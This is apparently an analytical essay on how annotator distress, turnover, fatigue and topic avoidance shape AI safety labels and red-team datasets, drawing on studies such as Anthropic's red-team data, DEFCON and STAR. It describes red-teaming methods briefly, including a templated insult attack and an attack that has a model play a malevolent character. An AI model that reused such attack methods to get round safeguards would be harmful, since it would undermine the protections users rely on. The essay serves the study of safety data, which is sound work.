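| Everyone with data | 17.50 (311 people) | 18.65 (311 people) | 18.02 (131 people) |
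| The 131 with all three waves | 16.85 | 17.66 | 18.02 |
| The 180 without a third wave | about 18.0 | about 19.4 | no data |

Savio and colleagues do not report the bottom row, but it can be calculated from the other two. At the second wave, the mean burnout score was 18.65 for all 311 people and 17.66 for the 131. Subtracting 131 × 17.66 from 311 × 18.65 and dividing by the remaining 180 people gives about 19.4. The 180 who later disappear from the data were therefore slightly more burnt out than the 131 who remain, and the average falls because it no longer includes them.

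These differences are small. The 1.7-point gap at the second wave is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and both groups average in the low range. Among the 131, the rise from 17.66 to 18.02 could easily be due to chance. Their rise of just over one point over the whole period is statistically significant but also small.

Savio and colleagues say they don't know why the 180 moderators didn't complete a third survey wave, so we can't conclude that burnt-out moderators quit. Some may have left TaskUs, some may have ignored the survey, and others may have joined too late to reach a third wave before the study ended.

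Judging by the published counts, late joining probably explains most of the absences. Savio and colleagues added a stress questionnaire to the last two rounds of the survey, in May and November 2023, and 110 people answered it in their first wave. All 110 also have a second wave, so they must have joined in May and could not have had a third wave, because the surveys stopped after November. That leaves at most 70 people who quit or did not respond, out of about 200 who had joined early enough for a third wave.

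The figure of 19.4 therefore mostly describes people who joined later, so we can't use it to estimate how burnt out the quitters were. The later recruits may have had harder assignments, or the people who actually quit may have had much higher scores than the rest. We can't separate these two explanations using the published averages. The calculation still shows how a change in who is on the team can make a workforce look as if it is recovering.

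The study probably misses the people who disliked the work most. All 311 moderators answered a survey after at least five months in the job, so anyone who quit in the first few weeks is missing from the results. TaskUs had also screened applicants for psychological suitability before hiring them. Savio and colleagues found no significant rise in secondary traumatic stress, the distress that comes from exposure to other people's trauma. This is encouraging for moderators who pass the screening and last five months, but it doesn't show how a typical recruit would react.

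### Distressed people who stay

People who remain in the job may also be suffering. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at an international entertainment company, about 80% of its moderators and an unusually high response rate for such a survey. They had been in the role for nearly 21 months on average. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 29% had low well-being. A third scored at a level that clinicians associate with depression.

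Moderators who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. This is consistent with the material causing distress, although people who are already distressed may find more of what they see upsetting. Many moderators with considerable distress were still coming to work, so attrition had not left the company with only people who were little affected by the material.

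The main reason to expect this is economic. BehanBox and the University of Queensland describe how a shortage of jobs leads Indian data workers and moderators to accept bad conditions. That shortage also gives them reason to stay. The next best job may also be worse. Of the 89 moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved from customer support, half said the change had improved their well-being.

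But needing money doesn't keep people in every kind of work. Chandler and Kapelner cite a survey in which Mechanical Turk was the main source of income for 27% of its Indian workers and 14% of its American workers. Yet in their own experiment, only 67% of the Indian workers completed an image, compared with 85% of the Americans. The two groups differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of poverty. But someone who depends on crowd work would plausibly leave a task that pays badly for the time it takes and look for a better one, which is harder for an employee on a monthly salary to do.

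Annotators who stay in the job, like those who accept a task, may therefore still mind the material. Suppose two annotators are equally upset by sexual violence, but only one has a partner with a good salary. If that annotator resigns, the team still has an equally sensitive one, whose labels may or may not have changed under the strain. The developer can't tell from the resignation rate alone whether the remaining team is less sensitive than the original, or by how much.

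### What turnover would do to a dataset

Reliable public turnover figures for content moderators or safety annotators do not seem to exist. Savio and colleagues could not distinguish people who left the company from people who didn't answer the survey, and they recommend that future studies record attrition and make this distinction. In their third wave, the loss was no more than about 35% of those who had joined early enough. That figure includes non-response and excludes everybody who left in the first months, so it should not be presented as a turnover rate for the industry.

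Average length of service is a poor measure of how many people leave. Moderators at the company Spence and DeMarco studied had averaged about 21 months, while respondents to an earlier anonymous online survey had averaged about 52 months. Neither figure includes people who had already left, and a company that has just hired many people will have a low average even if nobody quits.

Turnover could matter a great deal even when a company replaces everyone who leaves. Let *p* be the share of new recruits who find the material hard to bear, and suppose that they stay for *a* months, while the other recruits stay for *b* months. If everyone labels at the same speed and the company fills every vacancy from the same kind of applicants, the first group will eventually produce this share of the labels:

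*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

For example, if half of the recruits find the material hard to bear and stay for 3 months, and the other half stay for a year, the first group produces only 1.5 / (1.5 + 6), or 20%, of the labels, even though the company hired equal numbers of both. Nobody has published the values of *a* and *b* for a real safety-labelling team, so this only illustrates what could happen.

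Crowd projects can have a similar imbalance because some workers do one task and others keep coming back. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) studied workers who checked descriptions of images, and 1,134 people completed 11,666 tasks, or about ten each. A few people can also write a large share of the attacks in red-teaming.

### Losing a whole team

Sometimes the work ends because one company stops dealing with another, rather than because annotators decide to leave. In 2023, TIME magazine reported that Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled toxic text for OpenAI, had ended the contract early. In 2026, Sama made workers redundant after another client, Meta, withdrew.

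Such a break, unlike individual resignations, removes tolerant and sensitive annotators alike. But it can replace the team's shared knowledge and background all at once. If a contract moves from Nairobi to Manila, the new annotators may be equally skilled and still interpret an insult, a religious reference or a threat differently. They will also lack what the old team had learned about difficult cases.

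When a new team replaces the old one all at once, the developer at least knows the date of the change. It can have the new team label a sample of the old team's items and look for differences before combining the two sets of labels. Gradual turnover has no such date, and the annotators who left may no longer be available to label anything for comparison.

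## How dislike changes the labels of those who stay

An annotator who dislikes the material but keeps the job may go on labelling exactly as before. If the dislike does affect the labels, it could do so in four ways. In *satisficing*, the annotator gives an answer just good enough to pass. In *desensitisation*, the annotator gets used to the material and needs to see something worse before calling it harmful. In *sensitisation*, the material becomes harder to bear and milder items start to count as harmful. In *avoidance*, the annotator quickly marks an item "not harmful" to get it off the screen or avoid further questions about it.

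The table lists the trace we expect each to leave. These expectations follow from the definitions, and no study cited here has looked for all four in one set of harm labels.

| Route | Speed | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Faster on everything | Long runs of one answer, and mistakes even on obvious items |
| Desensitisation | Little change, or faster | Fewer "harmful" answers on borderline items, but correct answers on obvious ones |
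| Sensitisation | Little change, or slower | More "harmful" answers on borderline items |
| Avoidance | Faster on upsetting items | More "not harmful" answers wherever that answer saves exposure or work |

The share of "harmful" labels could fall because annotators have become hardened, because tired ones click "not harmful" by default, or because some want to skip a follow-up question. A developer who tracks only that share can't tell these causes apart.

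### Speed and repetition

Practice makes annotators faster, so speeding up doesn't necessarily mean they have stopped caring. Workers in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* spent an average of 299 seconds on their first statement and 180 on their eighth. The quality score for their judgements was 0.63 on the first and 0.655 on the eighth, with some dips in between, so they got much faster without clearly getting worse.

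Long runs of identical labels are more suspicious. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts in batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for two of the three. For those two, runs of five or more also became more common in the later batches, when agreement between annotators fell most steeply.

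This looks like people labelling on autopilot, but run length also depends on the mix of texts. If the items come in random order and an annotator gives each label *k* to a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of them, the average run length will be about:

1 / (1 − Σ*p<sub>k</sub>*²)

When texts arrive in random order and three labels are equally common, the average run of identical labels is 1.5 texts long. If one label rises to 60% and the others fall to 20% each, the average is 1.8. A change in the texts could therefore produce an increase from 1.5 to 1.8 without any loss of care by the annotator.

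The mix matters even more in safety labelling. In OpenAI's classifier project, about 3.4% of random texts and 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired. At those rates, a perfectly careful annotator would produce runs averaging about 15 identical answers on the random texts and about 2 on the others. A developer looking for annotators who have stopped paying attention therefore has to compare their runs with what chance would produce.

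### Steady quality over thousands of tasks

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* is the main evidence that people can repeat a task for a very long time without getting much worse at it. The researchers analysed image-labelling work on Mechanical Turk, some of it spread over nine months, and focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks. Between the start and end of each worker's time on a task, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them. For checking other people's questions and answers, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 89.0%, and the time per check fell by about a quarter.

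A few workers did satisfice, repeatedly writing nearly identical sentences that would fit almost any picture. The researchers put about 7% of the describers and 2% of the question writers in this group. The sentences were usually true, so an accuracy check alone would have missed these workers.

The researchers then tested whether workers do only enough to get their work accepted. They had 1,134 people check image descriptions and rated them on obvious test questions, such as whether "a very tall sailboat" describes a woman in a white dress. Some workers had to get 96% of the recent test questions right, and others only 70%. Half of the workers could see both their rating and the standard. Average ratings were between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so workers under the 70% standard didn't let their accuracy drop to that level.

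The stricter standard affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they had to reach 96%, 200 stopped once they fell below it. Almost everyone who could see the 70% standard carried on, even after a period of poor work. Workers who fell short of a demanding standard mostly left instead of improving, so a team's average quality can stay steady partly because its weaker members have left.

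This is strong evidence against the idea that repetitive work inevitably makes people careless, but weaker evidence about safety labelling. Pictures of zebras aren't upsetting, and crowdworkers can take a break when they are tired, while an employee with a daily quota may not be able to. People can also become careless with harmless images, as Chandler and Kapelner's workers did when they heard that nobody would keep their labels.

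The study judged accuracy by the majority view of other workers. This was reasonable for factual questions, and when new workers checked 15,000 items six months later, their majority verdicts matched the old ones 99.3% of the time. But if a whole team of harm annotators gradually became less sensitive to harm, this measure would miss the change because the majority view would shift too.

### Layout, order and tiredness

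Even small changes in how annotators work can alter harm labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 917 people in the United States labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts and collected three judgements of every tweet under each layout. They then trained separate BERT language models on the labels from each layout and tested them on a mixture of labels from all five. Accuracy here is the average of the shares of positive and negative labels that a model predicted correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

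| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offence first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offence | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
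| All tweets for offence, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Putting both questions on one screen produced the fewest hate labels and the fewest offence labels. Some annotators may have saved effort by ticking only one box when both applied. Seeing the two options together may also have led people to distinguish more sharply between hate and offence, and Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

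The last two layouts give more direct evidence about tiredness, because annotators went through up to 50 tweets and then saw them all again with the other question. Annotators called 59.0% of the tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. The share they called hate speech fell in the same way, from 33.5% to 31.8%. Models also predicted the offence labels less well from the second half than from the first, as we would expect if tired annotators gave noisier answers. The hate speech labels showed no similar pattern.

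Kern and colleagues suspected fatigue but did not test for it. Another possible cause is that, by the second half, annotators had already read every tweet and answered a related question about it. The damage to the trained models seems limited. The model trained on second-half offence labels was about as accurate as the one trained on first-half labels, and accuracy differed by no more than 3 percentage points across all five layouts. The experiment didn't vary how much people disliked the tweets, so it can't show whether dislike makes any of these effects larger.

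*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a later work by the same group, reports that annotators became less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive the more they had already labelled. The effect was statistically significant but small. Desensitisation could explain it, but so could boredom or annotators learning what counts as hateful or offensive.

An annotator's label can also depend on the previous item. In an experiment Beck describes, annotators judged tweets less hateful when they followed a more hateful tweet. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one person working on the dataset noticed they gave texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. This *contrast effect* can look like desensitisation because mild harms seem milder after severe ones. But it depends on the neighbouring items, so it should fade when the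 queue becomes milder, whereas a desensitised annotator would keep the higher threshold.

Shuffling the items keeps contrast effects from always distorting the labels of the same ones. Active learning rules out a purely random order, and Beck warns that this could encourage order effects. A queue in which 40% of the texts are harmful might make borderline posts look milder than they would in a random sample, though nobody seems to have tested this in a safety-labelling queue.

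### Whether exposure moves the threshold

A direct test of desensitisation would give moderators or annotators the same borderline items at the start of the job and again months later. None of the studies cited here did this. The nearest evidence concerns belief in false news, where people tend to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* draws on 182 studies of it.

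Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested 199 moderators at TaskUs during their working day. The moderators first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19. After another task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. Half of all the headlines were true. The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Their professional experience therefore did not make them immune to the effect of repetition, and a moderator who sees the same false claim every day might become slower to flag it.

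In a second experiment with 239 moderators, Lin and colleagues asked some of them to judge the headlines' accuracy when they first saw them. This removed the effect of repetition on false headlines. This is reassuring for safety labelling, because annotators already have to evaluate each item when they first see it. However, the experiments tested judgements of truth rather than harm, and only one repetition within a single session, so they can't show how a year of violent videos affects someone's sense of what counts as violent.

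We know even less about sensitisation. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) shows that the threshold for harm can fall. Annotators prompted to draw on their lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 in the control group. Ratings were higher whether or not annotators had relevant experience, and answers to the same item varied more. But the cause was this prompt, and only 104 people took part. An annotator repeatedly reminded of past abuse by upsetting posts might react similarly or might go numb, and the study doesn't show which.

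### Avoiding the next question

Many labelling forms ask follow-up questions when an annotator marks an item as harmful. They might ask for the category, the severity and the worst passage, so the annotator has to read the item again. Anyone who dislikes the material can avoid this by answering "not harmful". Survey researchers have long known that people give false answers to escape follow-up questions, and call this *motivated misreporting*.

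Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a similar temptation with 2,784 crowdworkers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. Half of the workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to enter the right ones. Those who had to enter corrections flagged fewer figures and missed more errors.

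The effect was weak. Workers who had to enter a correction also flagged fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. An accuracy score can therefore hide avoidance, because it gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms. In safety labelling, a missed threat may matter more than a false alarm, so a developer should count the two separately.

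Paying more for accuracy may not solve the problem either. Beck and colleagues offered some workers a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and hard to win, so a larger one might have worked.

Emissions tables are tedious but not upsetting. When material is upsetting, answering "not harmful" saves annotators both effort and exposure, so the temptation should be stronger, but this is an inference. The layouts that Kern and colleagues compared can't test it, because annotators saw the second question regardless of their answer to the first. A developer could test it by removing the follow-up questions for a random subset of annotators. If that group labels more of the same items harmful than the others do, the follow-up questions are probably deterring the others from using that label.

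### Random ratings, bad ratings and ratings from AI

Some people who stay in a job they dislike use AI to do it. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media in September, Cox (2026) reported on contractors who help improve OpenAI's models, for instance by rating ChatGPT's answers. Two of the three contractors he interviewed said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. One claimed to see people using AI "all the time". Another, who had felt no joy in the work and no sense of contributing to society, admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

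A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, felt guilty about the work and said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* gives a longer version of the quotation, in which the contractor says it feels like "getting paid to make AI worse".

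These accounts come from a few anonymous people and are about general rating work, not harm labels. They show that such behaviour happens, but not how common it is. The contractor's guilt was about helping to train AI, which is different from disgust at what is on the screen.

A rater who deliberately reversed their choices would do twice as much damage as one who chose at random. Suppose honest raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the overall figure falls to 77%. If that rater instead identifies the better answer as reliably as the others and then picks the opposite, it falls to 74%. Reversal should also be easier to spot, because that rater would disagree with colleagues far more often than chance would predict.

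AI-generated ratings may be harder to catch than AI-written text. Reviewers of the contractors' work look for repetitive wording and very fast turnaround, but a single-click rating has no wording to check. A capable model could also pass the obvious test questions meant to catch guessing.

### Separating drift from a change of people

If a team labels fewer posts harmful in July than in January, the annotators may have become hardened, or the sensitive ones may have left. Replacing even one person can change the figures substantially. In a small project on mental health stigma, *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two returning ones for the third round. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The average was about 40% for all three but 27% for the returning pair, so someone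 who saw only the team's average might think that the annotators had become more sensitive.

People who join later can differ from earlier recruits even when the developer uses the same platform and rules. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a project on paraphrases in news interviews, annotators who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer. The researchers couldn't explain this, and they recruited everyone at once for later studies. Language can matter too. Beck cites a study in which non-native English speakers living in the United States called fewer tweets hateful than native speakers. Hiring from a different group could therefore lower the share of tweets labelled hateful without anyone changing their mind.

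*Control items* can show whether a team flags less because its annotators have hardened or because the more sensitive ones have left. A developer hands out these items repeatedly to measure the annotators, not to collect new labels. Every annotator labels the same set on joining and again later. Suppose the team calls 50% of the set harmful in January and 40% in July. If everyone has hardened, the people who were there on both dates will have lowered their own rates by about ten points. But suppose half the team always flagged 60% of the set and the other half 40%, and the sensitive half was replaced by people who also flag 40%. The team's rate still falls by ten points, but the rates of the people who stayed don't change.

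Usually both happen at once. If a share *s* of the control labels comes from people who stayed, and the team stays the same size, then:

change in the team's rate = *s* × (change among those who stayed) + (1 − *s*) × (newcomers' rate − leavers' old rate)

The formula accounts for the change the developer sees, but it can't show how the people who left would have labelled in July. Their judgement may have been changing fastest.

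Obvious control items, like the sailboat question, catch carelessness but not a shift in threshold, because a hardened annotator will still recognise a death threat. Borderline items reveal such a shift better, and they spare people from seeing the worst material twice. Annotators may remember an item and repeat their old answer, which would hide drift, so the developer can prepare two sets of similar difficulty and decide at random which one each person sees first. The items should also appear at random places in the queue, so that the effects of contrast with neighbouring items average out.

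The test needs a fair number of annotators. If one annotator labels 50 borderline items early on and 50 similar ones later, the difference between the two rates will typically vary by about 10 percentage points by chance. This variation falls to roughly 2 points when the difference is averaged over 20 annotators, which is enough to detect a real drift of 5 or 6 points in the team but not to show that any one person has changed.

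Checking annotators less once they have proved reliable would remove the evidence that their threshold for labelling something harmful had moved. It is sensible for factual image tasks. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, workers' average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy near the end to within 3.4 percentage points on average, and the researchers suggest giving good workers fewer test questions. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, point out that most language research relying on human annotation tacitly assumes that people's labels stay stable over time.

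The developer also needs a dated record of changes to the work. New instructions, or a switch to blurred images, can shift everyone's labels on the same day, and someone comparing January's labels with July's would mistake that shift for gradual drift. The developer could measure how much of the shift came from each change by giving out control items just before and just after it.

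## Which harms end up with few labels

The red-team dataset that Anthropic released in August 2022 is some of the best public evidence on which harms people choose to write about. Crowdworkers wrote the attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, against models far weaker than current ones. Ganguli and colleagues described the collection in unusual detail, so we can examine whether reluctance explains why some topics came up rarely.

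### What Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote about

The dataset contains 38,961 attacks by 324 people, and about 50 of them wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Those 50 averaged more than 600 attacks each, compared with about 28 for everyone else. The mix of topics therefore depends heavily on what those 50 people liked to write about.

Workers had a lot of freedom. They were instructed to get the AI to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", given a short list of example topics, and encouraged to choose topics within their own risk tolerance. They completed sets of five conversations, typically on five different topics.

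Ganguli and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 attacks to find out what they were about, half against a model trained with RLHF and half against one steered only by example conversations. Three reviewers read each transcript and could attach up to two of twenty topic tags. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying and cheating) and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were less common.

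The sample is too small for a precise estimate of how common a rare topic was. If 0.5% of all attacks concerned self-harm, we would expect about five in a sample of 1,000, but chance could easily produce anything from one to ten. The tagging may also have hidden some cases, because reviewers could choose only two tags per attack, and an attack about a gang that traffics children could fit four. Reviewers could also skip transcripts, so the most upsetting ones may have had fewer readers. The released data don't record skips, so nobody outside the project can check this.

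Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, sorted the same attacks differently. They converted each transcript into numbers representing its meaning, used those numbers to place it on a two-dimensional map, and had software merge neighbouring groups until twenty clusters remained. People then read and named the clusters. Of 3,767 randomly chosen Anthropic transcripts, 45% fell into the three clusters about crime, help with malicious acts, and drugs or explosives, while only 15% fell into the three about racism, demographic hate, and gender or race bias.

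Discrimination and hate speech led the reviewers' tags, but crime leads the clusters by a wide margin. Part of the difference probably comes from definitions, since a reviewer might tag a request for help with an assault as violence rather than crime. The clusters also reflect the model's replies, not just the attacks. Neither method gives a reliable figure for self-harm or child abuse, because small topics get merged into larger clusters. We can be fairly confident that some harms received few attacks, but less confident about which received the most.

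### How much reluctance could explain

Workers who could avoid upsetting topics may well have done so, and several of the rare tags cover topics that many people would find upsetting. But avoidance would have to be extremely common to be the only reason a topic is very rare.

If the people who refuse to write about a topic account for a share *a* of all attacks, and everyone else behaves as usual, the topic will receive 1 − *a* of the attacks it would otherwise have had. If ten of the 50 most prolific workers refuse, *a* is about 16%, so the topic receives about 84% of its usual attacks. If ten of the other 274 refuse, it receives more than 99%. Refusals would make a topic ten times rarer only if the people refusing accounted for 90% of all attacks. That is conceivable for child abuse, but harder to believe for terrorism, which films and video games routinely treat as entertainment.

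The released data allow a partial test of whether workers avoided certain topics, because each attack carries an anonymous number for its author. Suppose a topic would make up 1% of attacks if nobody minded writing about it. Someone who wrote 28 attacks would have about a 75% chance of never writing about it, so its absence would mean little. For someone who wrote 600, the chance would be only about 0.2%, so a researcher could check which topics are missing from the prolific workers' attacks. This calculation assumes that workers choose a topic afresh for each attack, which people who reuse a template don't do. Also, a worker who never wrote about self-harm may have never thought of it rather than avoided it.

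The 15 reviewers who answered Anthropic's well-being survey seem to have enjoyed the work, but the survey covered reviewing attacks, not writing them. The evidence about the writers, whose choices determined the topics, is mostly informal feedback. Enjoyment also doesn't rule out reluctance, since people may have enjoyed the task because they could avoid whatever upset them.

### Other reasons for a rare topic

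The instructions may have steered workers toward some harms over others. A worker asked for "obnoxious" and "offensive" replies will probably think of insults before self-harm, and the example topics may have had a similar effect. Anthropic could have tested this by showing randomly chosen workers different lists of topics. If self-harm attacks became common among workers whose list included self-harm, many of the missing attacks would be due to the instructions.

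Workers could also earn more per hour by choosing attacks that were quick to write. Mechanical Turk paid them between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could complete at least two sets an hour. Someone who finished a set in 15 minutes would have earned twice as much per hour as someone who took 30. Some workers reused the insult template, varying the group and the insult's first letter, which could produce 520 attacks from 20 groups and 26 letters. No equally simple template exists for a conversation in which a chatbot gradually encourages someone to hurt themselves.

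Workers seem to have favoured insults more because they were easy to write than because they easily succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues found that requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. If workers had mainly wanted to beat the model, they would probably have moved away from insults.

Crowdworkers' lack of expertise probably made their ratings of attacks about drugs and explosives less reliable without making such attacks rare, so it is a weaker explanation for the shortage of labels than it first appears. Ganguli and colleagues worried that crowdworkers could not judge whether instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine were accurate enough to be dangerous. The cluster about drugs and explosives still contains 9% of the Anthropic transcripts in the *STAR* analysis.

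Some topics may be missing because nobody thought of them. Anthropic's models had been trained on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs. They could have mentioned code in the instructions but kept them less prescriptive in the hope of encouraging creativity. Writing a harmful program is unlikely to distress many people, so this gap is best explained by the workers' limited coding skills and the lack of any mention of code in the instructions. The crowdworkers also missed an attack that Anthropic's staff found, which was to ask the RLHF model to play a malevolent character.

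The analysis by Weidinger and colleagues adds two useful comparisons. One is a set of attacks from DEFCON, a hacking conference. In 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers there tried to make leading language models produce harmful content, and Gillespie and colleagues describe a crowd that ranged from security consultants to children. The other is a set of conversations in which ordinary users of a chatbot had flagged its behaviour as undesirable. The percentages below come from adding up the published cluster counts:

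| Subject of the conversation | Anthropic | DEFCON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, malicious acts, drugs and explosives | 45% | 9% | 4% |
| Racism, hate, and gender or race bias | 15% | 7% | 6% |
| Passwords and personal data | 3% | 25% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |

Passwords attracted a far larger share of the attacks at DEFCON than at Anthropic, even though they are no more upsetting in one setting than the other. The audience, the models and the organisers' instructions all differed, so we can't say which mattered most. The contrast still shows that a topic can be rare for reasons unrelated to distress. Neither group of red-teamers focused much on bad advice, although users often complained about it. Many of those complaints may concern useless answers more than dangerous ones, so the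 30% doesn't measure missing harms.

Some harms are also rare in ordinary use. Self-harm, for example, was rare among the prompts that OpenAI sampled for its classifier. Red-teamers behave differently from ordinary users, but a category can still be small even if nobody avoids it. We can't measure the effect of reluctance because nobody knows how many attacks people would have written if the material hadn't bothered them.

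The explanations can also reinforce each other. A worker who finds writing about self-harm slightly unpleasant, has no example to copy and earns more by writing insults has three reasons to choose insults. Removing any one of them might change the decision, so the shortage can't be divided between them. Reluctance plausibly contributed to the shortage of attacks involving child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation, but the Anthropic data don't show that it was the main cause.

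### When the law prevents testing

A developer may have no data on sexual images of children because the test itself is a crime. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that British law prohibits creating or possessing this material in all contexts. A successful attack on an image model would produce illegal images, so most companies have relied on indirect and imperfect methods. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes a similar problem with extreme pornography and with intimate images of people who have not consented. The law either blocked companies that wanted to test for these or exposed them to significant legal risk. Because the barrier was legal, better pay and counselling for testers would not have filled these categories.

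The UK has since created a way to allow some testing. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's briefing for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the Act's "technology testing defence" as a power for a minister to let relevant organisations possess image generators for purposes such as testing what the generators can produce.

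Under the Act, companies still need the minister's authorisation before they can start testing. Under the procedure in the government's memorandum, the minister must first make regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft. The minister can then authorise particular testers, attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. Regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime, punishable by at most a fine. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers, and AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations.

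The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying something made or adapted for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It includes defences for people who investigate crime and for the security services. The offence was not in force at Royal Assent, and DWF reports that only certain parts of the Act took effect on 29 June. A developer therefore needs to check which provisions apply on the day of a test.

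None of this explains the shortage of child-abuse attacks in Anthropic's dataset. The workers who wrote the attacks were in the United States, used a text model, and finished years before the British reforms. Some may have avoided the subject for fear of breaking a law, whether or not it applied to a written conversation, but the published account doesn't address this. The legal explanation is much stronger for image models in Britain. Authorised testing there could still leave out some perspectives, since a handful of organisations would decide what to try.

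### Giving people topics to attack

Developers can assign topics to reduce the influence of red-teamers' own choices. In January 2024, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 225 red-teamers hold 8,360 conversations with one of its models. For each conversation, software randomly filled in a template with a rule for the red-teamer to make the model break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the template also named a target group defined by race, gender or both.

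Red-teamers still chose the specific topic and decided when to stop. DeepMind paid them for their time, so they earned no more by rushing through easy attacks than by writing careful ones.

The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the target groups, but there were fewer conversations about non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men because Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit as many participants from those groups as they wanted. *STAR* relied on members of the target group to judge most of these conversations and to write half of the attacks, so having too few participants limited the data, even though the software could assign the topic any number of times.

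Assignment clearly changed what people wrote about. In the cluster analysis, 51% of the *STAR* conversations concerned racism, hate, or gender or race bias, more than three times the share in Anthropic's data. Medical topics made up 14%, compared with 4% in Anthropic's data. But the *STAR* conversations were not more evenly spread overall. The three largest clusters held 56% of them, compared with 52% of Anthropic's. Weidinger and colleagues present their method as a way to control which risks people explore, and these results support that claim, which is more modest than a claim of even coverage.

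A list of assignments also tends to omit harms that its writers overlook. None of the sampled *STAR* conversations fell into the cluster about software and image analysis, and only one fell into the cluster about mathematics. Gillespie and colleagues note that social media companies first relied on their own employees to judge harmful content and often underestimated the harms faced by women and marginalised ethnic groups. An AI company that writes its list of topics internally could repeat this mistake systematically. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list with open exploration. Their reviewers often used the tag "other", which shows that people found attacks outside the twenty listed topics.

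*STAR* does not show whether people would accept an assignment about child abuse or self-harm. Its main results concern hate speech and stereotypes, which are unpleasant but were not rare in Anthropic's data either. Participants could opt out, and the results do not include how many did. Someone who disliked an assignment could also choose a mild topic within it, such as a joke about women drivers when assigned hate speech against women. The developer would then have a full category but few severe attacks. Assigning the intensity of each attack, as *STAR* did, should reduce this problem, but people may still interpret "high" differently.

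The ratings show why filling a category with attacks is only part of the job. Weidinger and colleagues mostly gave conversations about a group to raters from that group, but they also collected ratings from outsiders. These are the shares of conversations in which raters said the model had definitely or probably broken the rule:

| Rule | Raters from the target group | Outsiders | Could chance explain the gap? |
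|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Unlikely (p < 0.01) |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | Easily (p = 0.37) |

For both rules together, the figure for group members is 45%, but the published figure for outsiders is 30% in the text and 39% in the accompanying table. Neither outsider figure fits with a rate of 41% for each rule. The separate results are safer to rely on, and they show a moderate difference for hate speech and no clear difference for stereotypes.

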